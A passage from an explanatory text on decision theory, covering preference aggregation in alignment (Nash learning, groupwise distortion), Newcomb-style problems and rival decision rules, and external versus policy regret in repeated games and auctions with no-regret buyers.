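The Nash mix beats or ties every permitted mix, including the best mix, which has the highest average utility. The expression therefore cannot be negative when the Nash mix is put first and the best mix second, so U(best)/U(Nash) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D. In the example with A, B and C, Nash learning compares A with B directly and selects A, because nearly three quarters of users choose A over B.

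Nash learning has the better guarantee, but the Borda count sometimes makes the better choice. When Z was on the list, the Borda count selected Y. If the 60 and the 40 always pick their preferred answer, Nash learning selects X with or without Z, because X beats each of the others 60% of the time. Its guarantee also weakens as β grows, because D grows too, and eventually the guarantee is no longer useful. Nash learning cannot recover strengths of preference that the comparisons do not contain.

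### Serving different people differently

One way round the problem is to give different answers to different people. If the admissions chatbot knows which students have low incomes, it can tell only those students about the Pell Grant. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to do this. Developers list groups of users in advance, such as people over a certain age or people with children, and a user can belong to several. The method learns one policy that takes a user's groups into account. With enough data, the distortion within every group is at most D, measured against the best single mix of answers for that group. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means no loss.

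They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, turning each person's ratings into one simulated comparison for training and using held-out ratings to measure the results. For the worst-off of six overlapping groups, the average distortion was 1.08. Ordinary Nash learning gave 1.28, which was worse than the 1.12 from serving the four coffees at random. It raised average utility across the whole population but lowered it for several groups.

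These losses are small, considering that people in the main test always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which makes D infinite. Real tastes may lead to smaller losses than the worst case. The experiment also kept every mix fairly close to an even split among the four coffees, which limited how badly any method could do. The researchers chose the groups after looking at part of the data, so the method's gains might be smaller with groups chosen without seeing any of the data.

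Another remedy is to ask each person more questions. The limit D applies to every method only when each person makes a single comparison. If one person answers enough questions, their choices reveal how much they value each outcome relative to the others. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the rules that allocate donor hearts in the United States. Participants compared the results of whole policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after a transplant, instead of choosing which of two patients should get a heart. About 40 comparisons per person were enough to estimate a weight for each goal, assuming that a policy's value is the weighted sum of its results on those goals.

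They then combined the weights and searched for the policy that scored best. This policy achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 66% for the current rules. It also did better on nearly every goal separately, which is more telling because the policy was designed to maximise the combined score, and which makes the exact weights less important. However, even 40 comparisons determine a person's weights only relative to one another. They can show that someone cares twice as much about deaths on the waiting list as about travel distance, but not whether that person has more at stake than anyone else.

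## Regret when the choice is evidence about the state

In the crop table, the probabilities of the states do not depend on the choice, which is one of the conditions for expected regret and expected utility to agree. But a choice can be evidence about a state it does not affect. Philosophers usually study this with stories about a predictor who forecast the choice and acted on the forecast before the chooser decided.

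### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The chooser can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. An extremely reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if they expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Utility equals the payoff in thousands of dollars.

| Option | One box forecast | Both boxes forecast |
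|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | 1,000 | 0 |
| Both boxes | 1,001 | 1 |

To score an option, *evidential decision theory* weights each result by the probability of the state given that the chooser picks that option. Taking one box is strong evidence that it is full, so that option scores about 1,000, against about 1 for taking both. *Causal decision theory* counts a link between option and result only if it is causal "rather than merely evidential", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. It therefore uses the same probabilities for both options and recommends taking both boxes, which brings 1 more in either state.

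The disagreement arises even when the predictor is barely better than chance. In Gallow's version, from *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, the sure prize is $10,000 and the forecasts are right only 51% of the time. Taking one box still has the higher evidential score, 510,000 against 500,000 for taking both.

*An odd decision theory* (Pruss, 2025) gives an example of why many philosophers side with the causal theory. Suppose a gene causes a horrible death and also makes people likely to choose one flavour of ice cream. Under evidential decision theory, a person should avoid that flavour, however good it tastes, even though avoiding it doesn't change whether they have the gene. David Lewis called this "managing the news". According to *Tournament Decision Theory* (Podgorski, 2022), most decision theorists now favour taking both boxes, though people outside the field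 are split.

Defenders of the evidential theory reply that people can notice their own inclinations before they choose. Someone who already feels drawn to the flavour learns nothing more about the gene by ordering it, so the probabilities no longer depend on the choice and the two theories agree. Gallow objects that people cannot always observe their own inclinations and may not know how these lead to a choice. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) extends Simon Huttegger's newer attempt to reconcile the theories to decisions like the next one.

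### Death in Damascus

A traveller learns that Death will be waiting for them tomorrow in either Aleppo, where the traveller lives, or Damascus. Death predicts people's movements extremely well. Surviving is worth 1,000 and dying 0. Causal decision theory recommends going to whichever city is less likely to contain Death. But once the traveller decides on that city, the decision is evidence that Death will be there, so the theory recommends the other one.

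An option is *ratifiable* if it still has the highest causal expected utility given the evidence that the chooser has picked it. Neither city is ratifiable here. Since the two are equally bad, a traveller might be content to go to either. That indifference is harder to maintain in the asymmetric version, where being among friends adds 100 to any result in Aleppo.

| Option | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
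|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

The traveller will almost certainly die either way, so staying looks better, and evidential decision theory recommends it by 100 to 0. Causal decision theory recommends staying only if the probability that Death is in Aleppo is below 55%, and that probability depends on how likely the traveller thinks they are to stay. If they expect to stay at home because they know they are lazy, causal decision theory recommends crossing the desert.

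Some causal theorists have the traveller keep revising until their beliefs settle at a 55% chance that they will stay. But this only describes what the traveller believes, and they still have to be in one city or the other. Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) defends the basic theory and argues that problems of this kind are not counterexamples to it.

### Comparing the margins

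Another response keeps the causal comparison but makes it separately on the evidence of each choice. Write V_X(Y) for the expected utility of option Y given the evidence that the chooser picks X:

V_X(Y) = Σ *p(s | X)* · *u(Y, s)*.

When Y is X itself, this is the score that evidential decision theory maximises. When Y is a rival, it is what the rival would have brought, as judged by someone who knows they have picked X. The two-option rule prefers X to Y when

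V_X(X) − V_X(Y) > V_Y(Y) − V_Y(X).

Each side is a margin, the amount by which an option leads or trails its rival given the evidence that choosing it provides. In the asymmetric case, staying trails by 900 (100 against 1,000) and going trails by 1,100 (0 against 1,100). The traveller will regret either choice, but will regret staying less. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box trails by 1 and taking both leads by 1, so the rule selects taking both. The rule therefore gives the answer that most causal theorists want in Newcomb's problem and the answer that most people want in the asymmetric case.

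Several philosophers arrived at this rule. David Barnett calls it *graded ratifiability*, because it depends on how far an option is from being ratifiable, not just on whether it is. Gallow describes it as choosing the option that gives the best news about how much the choice improves things, while ignoring news about how good things already were. Wedgwood's theory gives the same answers when there are only two options.

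If the choice is not evidence about the state, V_X(Y) is just the expected utility of Y, whatever X is, and the rule reduces to maximising expected utility. Moving the terms around also shows what the rule does in the other cases. X wins when

V_X(X) + V_Y(X) > V_X(Y) + V_Y(Y).

Causal decision theory would make the same comparison for someone who thought they were equally likely to choose either option. Podgorski counts it as a strength that the rule does not use the chooser's predictions about their own choice, but in effect the rule replaces those predictions with equal probabilities. That removes the problem with the lazy traveller, although nobody who has made up their mind thinks they are equally likely to choose either option.

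### Ten thousand or a million

Podgorski also describes a case in which the margins and the results point in opposite directions. The chooser takes box A or box B. If the predictor forecast A, they put $10,000 in box A and nothing in box B. If they forecast B, they put $1,000 in box B and, yesterday, paid $1 million into the chooser's bank account. In thousands of dollars, the results are:

| Option | A forecast | B forecast |
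|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,000 |
| B | 0 | 1,001 |

A beats B by 10 given the evidence that choosing A provides, while B beats A by only 1 given the evidence that choosing B provides, so the rule picks A. People who follow the rule end up with 10, while people who choose B end up with 1,001. This gap has no upper limit, because even a deposit of $1 billion would leave both margins unchanged. Evidential decision theory picks B, while causal decision theory picks A unless the chooser starts out more than about 91% sure that the predictor forecast B.

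If someone wants money and knows that B-choosers have a hundred times as much as A-choosers, a rule that leads them to choose A seems to be the wrong one. Philosophers call this the "why aren't you rich?" objection. It is stronger if people can settle on a rule before the predictor makes the forecast. Becoming the sort of person who chooses B would then help to cause the deposit, so even causal decision theory would recommend it.

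The reply is that by the time of the choice, the predictor has already either made the deposit or left the account empty. An A-chooser whose account is empty would have had 10 less by taking B. B-choosers are rich because of what the predictor did yesterday, and they would be almost exactly as rich if they had taken A. Wedgwood's principle in "Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem" supports this reply, since it allows comparisons only between options in the same state.

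This reply has some support in Newcomb's problem that it lacks here. People who take one box give up 1 for certain, so the causal theorist can point to a mistake. People who choose B in Podgorski's case don't make that mistake, because on their own evidence B brings 1 more than A would have. They are richer, and by causal standards they have nothing to regret. The only thing that counts against B is that its advantage over A is smaller than the advantage A would have had over B in a different state.

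Podgorski doubts that anyone could have a reason to insist on B except the wish for good news, which would also lead them to take one box in Newcomb's problem. But a theory by Frank Arntzenius, described in Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, can recommend B and still recommend taking both boxes. It first finds the stable states of mind, those in which the chooser sees no reason to change course, and then allows only the options that belong to the best of them. If "best" means having the highest expected utility, the theory recommends B. In Newcomb's problem it recommends taking both boxes, because being set on both is the only stable state.

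A more cautious answer permits both options. Podgorski reports that Bassett, a critic of Wedgwood's theory, considers both rational. Pruss proposes that an option is permissible if causal decision theory would permit it on the evidence that the chooser had picked it, and both A and B pass this test. Podgorski notes that the two-option rule could also permit both if it compared margins only when neither option was ratifiable. A rule based on plain regret could do so too, because each option is the best available on the evidence that it was chosen, and so has an expected regret of zero. The two-option rule picks A only because it also credits an option for the margin by which it beats the other, the same feature that made Robert's theory go wrong when an option had a near-copy.

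Removing that credit doesn't solve the problem when neither option is ratifiable. In an example by the philosopher Andy Egan, pressing a button kills all psychopaths, and almost certainly only a psychopath would press it. Wedgwood gives pressing a utility of −90 if the chooser is a psychopath and 10 if not, and gives not pressing 0 either way. Pressing is therefore worse by 90 if the chooser is a psychopath, and not pressing is worse by 10 if not, so the rule sensibly recommends not pressing. Schwarz, in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, raises the 10 to 100. Not pressing is now worse by 100 for a non-psychopath, and the rule recommends pressing, even though almost everyone who presses still dies instead of getting the 100. A large enough prize for non-psychopaths would have the same effect however bad death is.

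Wedgwood discusses a case with a similar result. If the predictor forecast Left, the left box holds $100 and the right $120. If they forecast Right, the left box holds $1,000 and the right $500. When the forecast is correct, choosing Left yields $20 less than the other box holds, and choosing Right yields $500 less, so the rule picks Left and the chooser gets $100 instead of $500. Wedgwood finds this acceptable but reports that many of the philosophers he asked did not. Someone who wants to have made the best of whatever situation they were in can defend Left, but it is hard to defend for someone who only wants the money and can foresee what each choice will pay.

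### The road to Babylon

With three options, each option has two margins, which the theory has to combine. One way is to add up each option's values on the evidence of every possible choice. This agrees with the two-option rule when there are two options, but fails with three. Suppose the traveller could also go to Babylon, where Death's more sadistic brother would torture and kill them, for a utility of −500. If Death predicts that they will choose Babylon, he leaves them to his brother and goes to Aleppo. The totals are then 1,300 for Aleppo and 2,000 for Damascus, so by this method the traveller should cross the desert to certain death in Damascus. Adding Babylon leads to this recommendation even though nobody would choose to go there.

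Wedgwood's *benchmark theory* avoids that mistake by scoring an option only on its own evidence. It measures the option against the average of all the options in each state:

score(*a*) = Σ *p(s | a)* · [*u(a, s)* − average over *b* of *u(b, s)*].

Every option has the same benchmark in a given state, but each option's score averages the benchmarks with different probabilities, so they no longer cancel. Podgorski shows this with another version of Babylon, in which Death's sister is on the road to Aleppo and will bring the traveller back if Death is waiting there.

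| Option | Aleppo forecast | Damascus forecast | Babylon forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Go to Babylon | 100 | −500 | −500 |
| Average | 400 | 200 | 200 |

Staying in Aleppo falls 300 short of its benchmark (100 against 400), going to Damascus falls 200 short (0 against 200), and going to Babylon falls 700 short. Benchmark theory therefore recommends Damascus, which has the smallest shortfall. Without Babylon, a dominated option, it would recommend Aleppo.

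The theory can even recommend the dominated option itself. Suppose going to Babylon is always worth −1, and if Death predicts Babylon, his relatives will catch the traveller in any city, which is also worth −1. Staying then falls about 266 short of its benchmark, and going to Damascus about 366 short. Babylon matches its benchmark exactly, because every option is worth −1 when Death predicts Babylon. The theory therefore recommends going to Babylon for −1 over staying in Aleppo for 100.

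Wedgwood's solution is to exclude options that do not deserve serious consideration, including all dominated ones, before calculating the averages. He sees this as natural, because a dominated option does worse than the option that dominates it wherever the benchmark lies. Podgorski calls the exclusion ad hoc, pointing out that evidential decision theory would also recommend taking both boxes if dominated options were excluded first. The philosopher Rachael Briggs found that the exclusion can be avoided by adding a trillionth of a unit to one of Babylon's results. Babylon is then no longer dominated, so it must be considered, and the theory recommends it again.

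Schwarz has an example without any travel. The chooser can press a red button, a green button or neither, while a duplicate twin in another room faces the same choice and will almost certainly do the same. The results are in dollars:

| Option | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 30 | 200 |
| Green | 55 | 0 | 40 |
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 60 |
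| Average | 40 | 30 | 100 |

The scores are −35 for red, −30 for green and −40 for neither, so benchmark theory recommends green. The chooser then gets nothing, although $60 was available for certain. Schwarz objects that a theory should not exclude dominated options in advance if its own principles rank them best.

Excluding green does not help the chooser either. Red then falls 27.5 short of the new average and pressing neither falls 70 short, so the theory recommends red, which pays $5. The two-option rule itself causes this failure, because red trails by 55 and pressing neither trails by 140. The sure $60 loses because it is compared with a $200 prize that almost nobody who presses red will receive.

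In another of Schwarz's cases, no option is dominated, so excluding dominated options changes nothing. If the twin does the same as the agent, pressing red pays $10, pressing green pays $5 and pressing neither pays nothing. Benchmark theory recommends pressing neither, because pressing green when the twin presses neither loses $40, which lowers the benchmark in that state. Evidential decision theory and the versions of causal decision theory that Schwarz considers sensible recommend pressing red.

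### Why no single score will work

Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, suggests that these failures arise because rules for choosing resemble rules for voting, with the chooser's possible future selves as the voters. The self who has gone to Aleppo ranks the cities on the evidence that Death is there, and the self who has gone to Damascus ranks them on the evidence that Death is in Damascus. In most decisions the selves agree, and any sensible rule follows them, but when they disagree, rules for choosing run into the same paradoxes as rules for voting.

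Briggs proved that no overall ranking can always meet two conditions. First, one option should rank above another if every self ranks it at least as high and some self ranks it higher. Second, the comparison between two options should depend only on the views of the two selves who choose them. Wedgwood rejects the first condition. His theory scores each option using only the view of the self who chooses it, and selects the option with the highest score.

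Podgorski proves a related result using menu independence. If a theory gives each option one overall score calculated from the V values, menu independence requires the ranking of X and Y to depend only on the four values that involve just those two options: V_X(X), V_Y(Y), V_X(Y) and V_Y(X). The proof uses one table, in which the letters stand for any numbers.

| Value of | If the chooser picks A | If the chooser picks B | If the chooser picks C |
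|---|---|---|---|
| A | *p* | *q* | *p* |
| B | *r* | *s* | *t* |
| C | *p* | *u* | *p* |

1. The four values that decide between A and C are all *p*. Swapping the two options would change nothing, so neither can rank above the other, and their scores must be equal.
2. Since A and C have equal scores, they must compare with B in the same way.
3. The comparison of A with B can use only *p*, *s*, *r* and *q*. The comparison of C with B can use only *p*, *s*, *t* and *u*.
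4. These comparisons must agree whatever *r*, *q*, *t* and *u* are, so none of those four numbers can make a difference. Only *p* and *s* can.

The numbers *p* and *s* are V_A(A) and V_B(B), the expected utility of each option given that it is chosen. Any menu-independent score must therefore depend only on V_X(X), and the only reasonable theory of that kind is evidential decision theory, which implies taking one box. Anyone who wants to take both boxes has to give up either menu independence or the single score.

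### Tournaments

Podgorski gives up the score. In *tournament decision theory* each pair of options plays a match, and the two-option rule decides who wins. X defeats Y if

V_X(X) − V_X(Y) + V_Y(X) − V_Y(Y) > 0,

and they tie if the sum is zero. A further rule then picks the winners of the tournament, which are the permissible options. Podgorski uses the *top cycle*, the smallest set of options that each defeat every option outside the set. If one option defeats all the others, it is the only winner. If three options defeat one another in a circle and all defeat a fourth, the three share the win.

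The theorem does not apply, because the top cycle does not add the results of pairwise comparisons into a score. A third option cannot change the result of a comparison between two others, though it can change which of them are permissible. In all the Babylon cases, Aleppo defeats both Damascus and Babylon, so the traveller stays at home. The top cycle also never permits a dominated option unless it permits the option that dominates it, and adding an impermissible option never changes which of the others are permissible.

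Tournaments do well in another variation, by Arif Ahmed. In the symmetric version of Death in Damascus, the traveller can pay 1 to let a coin choose the city, and Death cannot predict the coin. Buying the coin is worth 499 on average, while choosing either city directly is worth almost nothing. The coin defeats both cities. Causal decision theory never recommends buying it, because whatever the traveller believes about Death's location, at least one city has a higher expected utility. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells raise a similar objection. In reply, Solomon (2025) argues in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that a version of the causal theory that allows for risk aversion can sometimes recommend playing safe.

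The trouble comes when the matches form a circle. Podgorski discusses a case by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden called Three Crates, with a perfect predictor:

| Option | A forecast | B forecast | C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B defeats A by 1, C defeats B by 1, and A defeats C by 1,000. All three are in the top cycle, so all three are permissible. But everyone knows beforehand that a chooser who takes A will get 1,000 and one who takes B or C will get nothing. Hare and Hedden argue that causal theorists are committed to a worse conclusion, that only C is permissible, because only C is ratifiable.

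Podgorski finds it reasonable to permit all three options in such a puzzling case. Without C, A would be impermissible because B dominates it, but adding C makes A permissible. Podgorski regards this menu effect as about the worst the theory can produce. Still, the result is a poor guide to what the chooser values. Margins decide which option wins each match, but the tournament then ignores them, so a defeat by 1 counts as much as a defeat by 1,000. Picking the winners differently would not help, because every standard method treats a cycle of three as a three-way tie, as Podgorski notes.

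Schwarz's buttons are a harder case for tournaments than Three Crates. Red defeats pressing neither by 85, pressing neither defeats green by 80, and green defeats red by 20, so all three options are permissible. Green is permissible even though it almost certainly pays nothing and pressing neither pays $60 whatever the twin does. The rule against permitting dominated options on their own doesn't exclude green, because the option that dominates it is also permissible.

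### Using the size of the wins

Barnett accepts circular preferences of this kind. Gallow thinks they are irrational and breaks the circle by dropping its weakest preference. Gallow's method lists all the pairwise preferences by margin, largest first, and works down the list, striking out any preference that would complete a circle with the ones above it. In Three Crates this rules out C, because the preference for A over C has a large margin and comes first in the list. When several preferences are equally strong, Gallow considers different ways of ordering them and permits any option that ranks first under at least one of those orderings.

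Keeping the margins is an improvement, but it can't correct a pairwise comparison that the wrong option won. In Schwarz's button case, Gallow's method keeps the wins by 85 and 80 and discards green's win over red, so the chooser presses red and gets $5.

Gallow's method can also recommend a dominated option, and in one case this helps. Spencer and Wells describe a predictor who puts $100 in whichever of two boxes she expects the chooser not to point to. She is always right about people who point with their left hand, but right only half the time about people who point with their right. Using the right hand also costs a small fee, so pointing to either box right-handed is dominated by pointing to the same box left-handed. Yet people who use their left hand get nothing, while those who use their right get $50 on average, minus the fee.

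Each right-handed option loses to its left-handed counterpart by a tiny margin but defeats the opposite left-handed option by nearly 100. Gallow's method gives priority to the large wins, so it recommends the right hand. The top cycle permits either hand because all four options are in the same cycle. So respecting dominance is not always good for a chooser who wants the money, and Podgorski's guarantees about dominated options matter less than they first seem to.

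Causal decision theory may be no better at handling menus. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* presents a decision in which the theory appears to violate menu independence, leading to exploitable behaviour and long-run poverty. Gallow urges caution about that conclusion, arguing that causal theorists need a better account of when a choice from a smaller menu is part of the larger decision.

### The price of a stable answer

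The two-option rule, tournaments and Gallow's own method all give advice that does not change as the chooser makes up their mind. In his later paper on the sure-thing principle, Gallow proves that no plausible rule with this stability can satisfy a causal version of Savage's principle. Under that version, if the choice has no effect on whether some event happens, and two options are equally good if it doesn't happen, the comparison between them should depend only on their outcomes if it does.

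No stable theory can satisfy this principle if it also meets two modest conditions. The theory must never recommend an option whose best result is worse than the worst result of every other option, and for people who are neutral about risk, it must treat an expected amount like a known one. If the first condition is made slightly stronger, a stable theory can't satisfy even a weaker version of the principle, which applies only when the two options have exactly the same result if the event doesn't happen. Evidential decision theory is stable, so it can't satisfy the principle under these conditions either. Ordinary causal decision theory satisfies the principle but is unstable.

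The proof relies on states in which the choice makes no difference, and these have a strange effect on the two-option rule. In the symmetric Death in Damascus, the two cities tie. Now suppose that some people carry a gene that will kill them tomorrow wherever they go, and that half the people who stay in Aleppo carry it but nobody who goes to Damascus does. The cities are equally bad for carriers and tied as before for everyone else, so by the sure-thing principle they should still tie.

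The rule now prefers Aleppo. Going to Damascus still trails by 1,000, but staying trails by only 500, because half the people who stay could not have saved themselves by leaving. If death from the gene is also more painful, with a utility of −500 in either city, the margins stay the same, because people who would have died in either city have nothing to regret. A traveller who follows the rule therefore stays in Aleppo, with an expected utility of −250, even though going to Damascus has an expected utility of about 0.

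## Regret over repeated decisions

In many repeated decisions, other people see each choice and respond to it, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who acts before the choice. The standard measure of success in these decisions is a form of regret that leaves out such responses, and someone can keep this regret at zero while earning about a third of what they could have earned.

### The best single option in hindsight

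Suppose the farmer plants wheat for three years, one wet, one dry and one mild. The harvests add up to 36. The best crop for each year's weather would have brought 56, but only a farmer with a perfect forecast could have managed that. *External regret* uses an easier benchmark, the best single option for the whole period. Maize every year would have brought 39, so the farmer's external regret is 3. In general,

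external regret = max over *b* of Σ *u*(*b*, *s*ₜ) − Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *s*ₜ),

where *a*ₜ is the option chosen in round *t* and *s*ₜ is the state in that round. In a game, the state is the other player's move.

A *no-regret* algorithm is a method of choosing whose average external regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds increases, whatever the sequence of states. Total regret can still grow, but only more slowly than the number of rounds.

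Always picking the option with the best record so far does not guarantee low regret. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that any method without randomness can fail completely, because an opponent who can predict each choice can make the chosen option yield 0 and every other option yield 1. The chooser then gets a total of 0, although at least one option would have yielded 1 in at least half the rounds.

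*Multiplicative weights*, also called exponential weights, gets round this by randomising:

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Multiply each option's weight by (1 + ε)^(*u*/*h*), where *u* is what that option would have paid in the round, *h* is the highest possible payoff, and ε sets how fast the weights change.

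With ε = 1, a wet year doubles maize's weight, raises wheat's to 1.52 and leaves millet's at 1. The farmer then plants maize with probability 44%, wheat with 34% and millet with 22%. If a dry year follows, the probabilities become 37%, 36% and 27%. The farmer needs to know what every crop would have yielded, perhaps by looking at the neighbours' fields. Variants of the method use only the farmer's own harvests but learn more slowly.

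For *k* options and *n* rounds, setting ε to √(ln *k* / *n*) keeps the expected external regret per round below

2*h* · √(ln *k* / *n*).

This limit needs no probabilities for the states, like the one minimax regret sets on a single decision, but it shrinks slowly as the decision is repeated. For the three crops, it is 11.5 a year after 30 years, nearly as much as maize yields on average, and it takes about 4,000 years to fall to 1. The method therefore suits software that bids in thousands of auctions a day better than it suits farmers.

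### Playing against tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player 0. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The table shows the results of playing 100 rounds against such a player.

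| Strategy | Earned | Best single move against the moves tit-for-tat actually made | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | Defect: 104 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | Defect: 500 | 200 |

Against tit-for-tat, the defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99. The defector's external regret is zero, because nothing earns more than defecting against an opponent who defects 99 times. The cooperator earns almost three times as much but has positive external regret, because this total is compared with the 500 that defecting would have earned from an opponent who cooperated in all 100 rounds. Tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

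Learning doesn't help. Defecting gives a payoff 2 higher than cooperating if the opponent cooperates in that round and 1 higher if the opponent defects, so every round of cooperation adds at least 1 to the regret for not always defecting. A no-regret algorithm must therefore defect in nearly every round, and against tit-for-tat it will get about 1 per round when 3 was available.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, trace the problem to the benchmark, which describes an impossible situation where the opponent reacts to the player's actual moves while the player secretly makes different ones. An algorithm can also lower its external regret by "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", provoking the opponent into making every option equally bad without earning more itself.

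The same thing can happen in a market. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (2024) considers a seller who can charge different buyers different prices. Doing so earns the seller more in any single round, but the buyers adapt, and any no-regret seller ends up earning less than it could have.

### Letting the opponent react

Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret*, which asks what a single option would have earned if the player had really chosen it from the start. Let *u*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ) be the utility in round *t*, which may depend on all the player's moves so far. Then

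policy regret = max over *b* of Σ *u*ₜ(*b*, …, *b*) − Σ *u*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ).

External regret replaces the first term with Σ *u*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *b*), which changes the current move but keeps the real history. Always cooperating against tit-for-tat would have earned 300, so the defector's policy regret is 196 and the cooperator's is zero.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low external regret. Tit-for-tat is a counterexample. Against it, a player can have low policy regret only by earning close to 3 a round, which requires cooperating almost all the time. Cooperating that often gives an external regret of about 2 a round, so no algorithm can keep both low against this opponent.

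Policy regret is much harder to minimise, because an opponent might punish the first move forever. Arora and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, some opponent can make its policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The opponent picks a move that the algorithm might open with and, if the algorithm plays it first, gives the algorithm the worst payoff in every later round. External regret is zero in this case, since no later move would have changed the payoff.

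A guarantee is possible if the opponent responds only to the last few moves. Arora and colleagues' method repeats each move for a batch of rounds and passes only the average result to an ordinary no-regret algorithm. Against tit-for-tat, with batches of 10 rounds, cooperating earns an average of 3 a round, or 2.7 if the previous batch was defection. Defecting earns 1, or 1.4 if the previous batch was cooperation. Cooperating earns more in either case, so the algorithm learns to cooperate.

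Batching slows learning. When players see only the payoffs of their own moves, the bound on total regret grows with the two-thirds power of the number of rounds instead of the square root. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

The benchmark is also still a single move, repeated every round. Cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last would have earned 302, so even the cooperator could have done slightly better. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding benchmark, a strategy that can respond to earlier moves and change over time. They prove that nobody can guarantee low regret against this benchmark unless it changes slowly and both it and the opponent have imperfect memories.

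A player who looks only at recent rounds may still lack an imperfect memory in the required sense, because players can carry information forward in their own moves. For example, if an opponent looks only at the last round and defects whenever either player defected in it, a single defection makes the opponent defect for ever, because each of its defections triggers the next.

Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of past moves fades exponentially. In its strict form, this assumption excludes tit-for-tat, whose probability of cooperating jumps between 0 and 1 after a single move. They offer three algorithms:

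- One relies on solving an optimisation problem that may be computationally intractable.
- Another minimises a simplified version of the regret, which considers changing the strategy in one round at a time. With two players, its guarantee covers a noisy version of tit-for-tat only if that player copies the last move at most 53% of the time, which is barely a reaction at all.
- The last allows an opponent who plays tit-for-tat with occasional random moves, but the opponent's strategy must change slowly.

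In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting hares alone is safer. In tests where both players used the simplified algorithm, it helped them reach the better outcome. This is encouraging for players who can agree on an algorithm, but we learn little from it about how one of them would do against a stranger.

Other work makes different assumptions about the opponent. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes that the opponent responds by a fixed rule to the learner's last few policies, so the response stops changing once the learner has kept to one policy for long enough. In *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization*, Masoumian and Wright (2024) consider an opponent with a fixed strategy and a limited memory of unknown length. Their algorithm learns the best reply and the length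 of the memory together. Its regret grows exponentially with that length, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this. If each player has two moves, an opponent who remembers one round can distinguish four histories, and one who remembers ten rounds can distinguish more than a million.

### Selling to a no-regret buyer

An opponent who knows how a learner learns can use that knowledge to plan its own moves. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) show this for repeated auctions in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*. They chose this setting partly because an earlier study had found that advertisers' bids on Bing were largely consistent with no-regret learning.

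In their example, a seller offers one item per round to a single buyer. The item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter, at random. The best fixed price earns the seller 0.25 a round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

The seller can do better by giving the item away for the first 600 rounds and charging 1 for the rest. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value and buys as long as buying has the better total. The table shows the buyer's expected gains and losses.

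| Value to the buyer | Rounds 1–600 (free) | Rounds 601–800 (price 1) | Rounds 801–1,200 (price 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 75 | −25 | −50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 75 | −75 | Does not buy | 0 |

The buyer gains so much from the free items that buying still looks better than not buying, so it keeps paying 1 for items worth 0.5 or 0.25. Those gains are used up by round 800 for items worth 0.25, but last until the end for items worth 0.5. The seller earns 200 between rounds 601 and 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 afterwards, when the buyer buys half the time. The total of 400 is a third more than the seller would earn from the best fixed price.

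The buyer's external regret is zero because, for each value of the item, neither always buying nor never buying would have earned more. But a buyer who refused to pay more than the item was worth would have kept 300 instead of 150.

This works against any *mean-based* algorithm, meaning one that rarely picks an option whose total so far is well below the best. Multiplicative weights and many other standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. By offering a larger choice of bids, the seller can take almost the whole value of the items, which is 600 here. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to auctions with several buyers. A buyer who never bids above the item's value loses less, but the seller can still earn 350 in the example.

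Braverman and colleagues point out that the buyer who pays 1 for something worth 0.5 doesn't know the seller's plan, and can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or a passing anomaly. They propose that the buyer also consider acting as if the item were worth less. A buyer with a value of 0.5 would then notice that the policy for a value of 0.25 had stopped buying in round 800 and was doing better. Against a buyer who learns this way, the seller can earn essentially no more than by charging the best fixed price.

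### Swap regret

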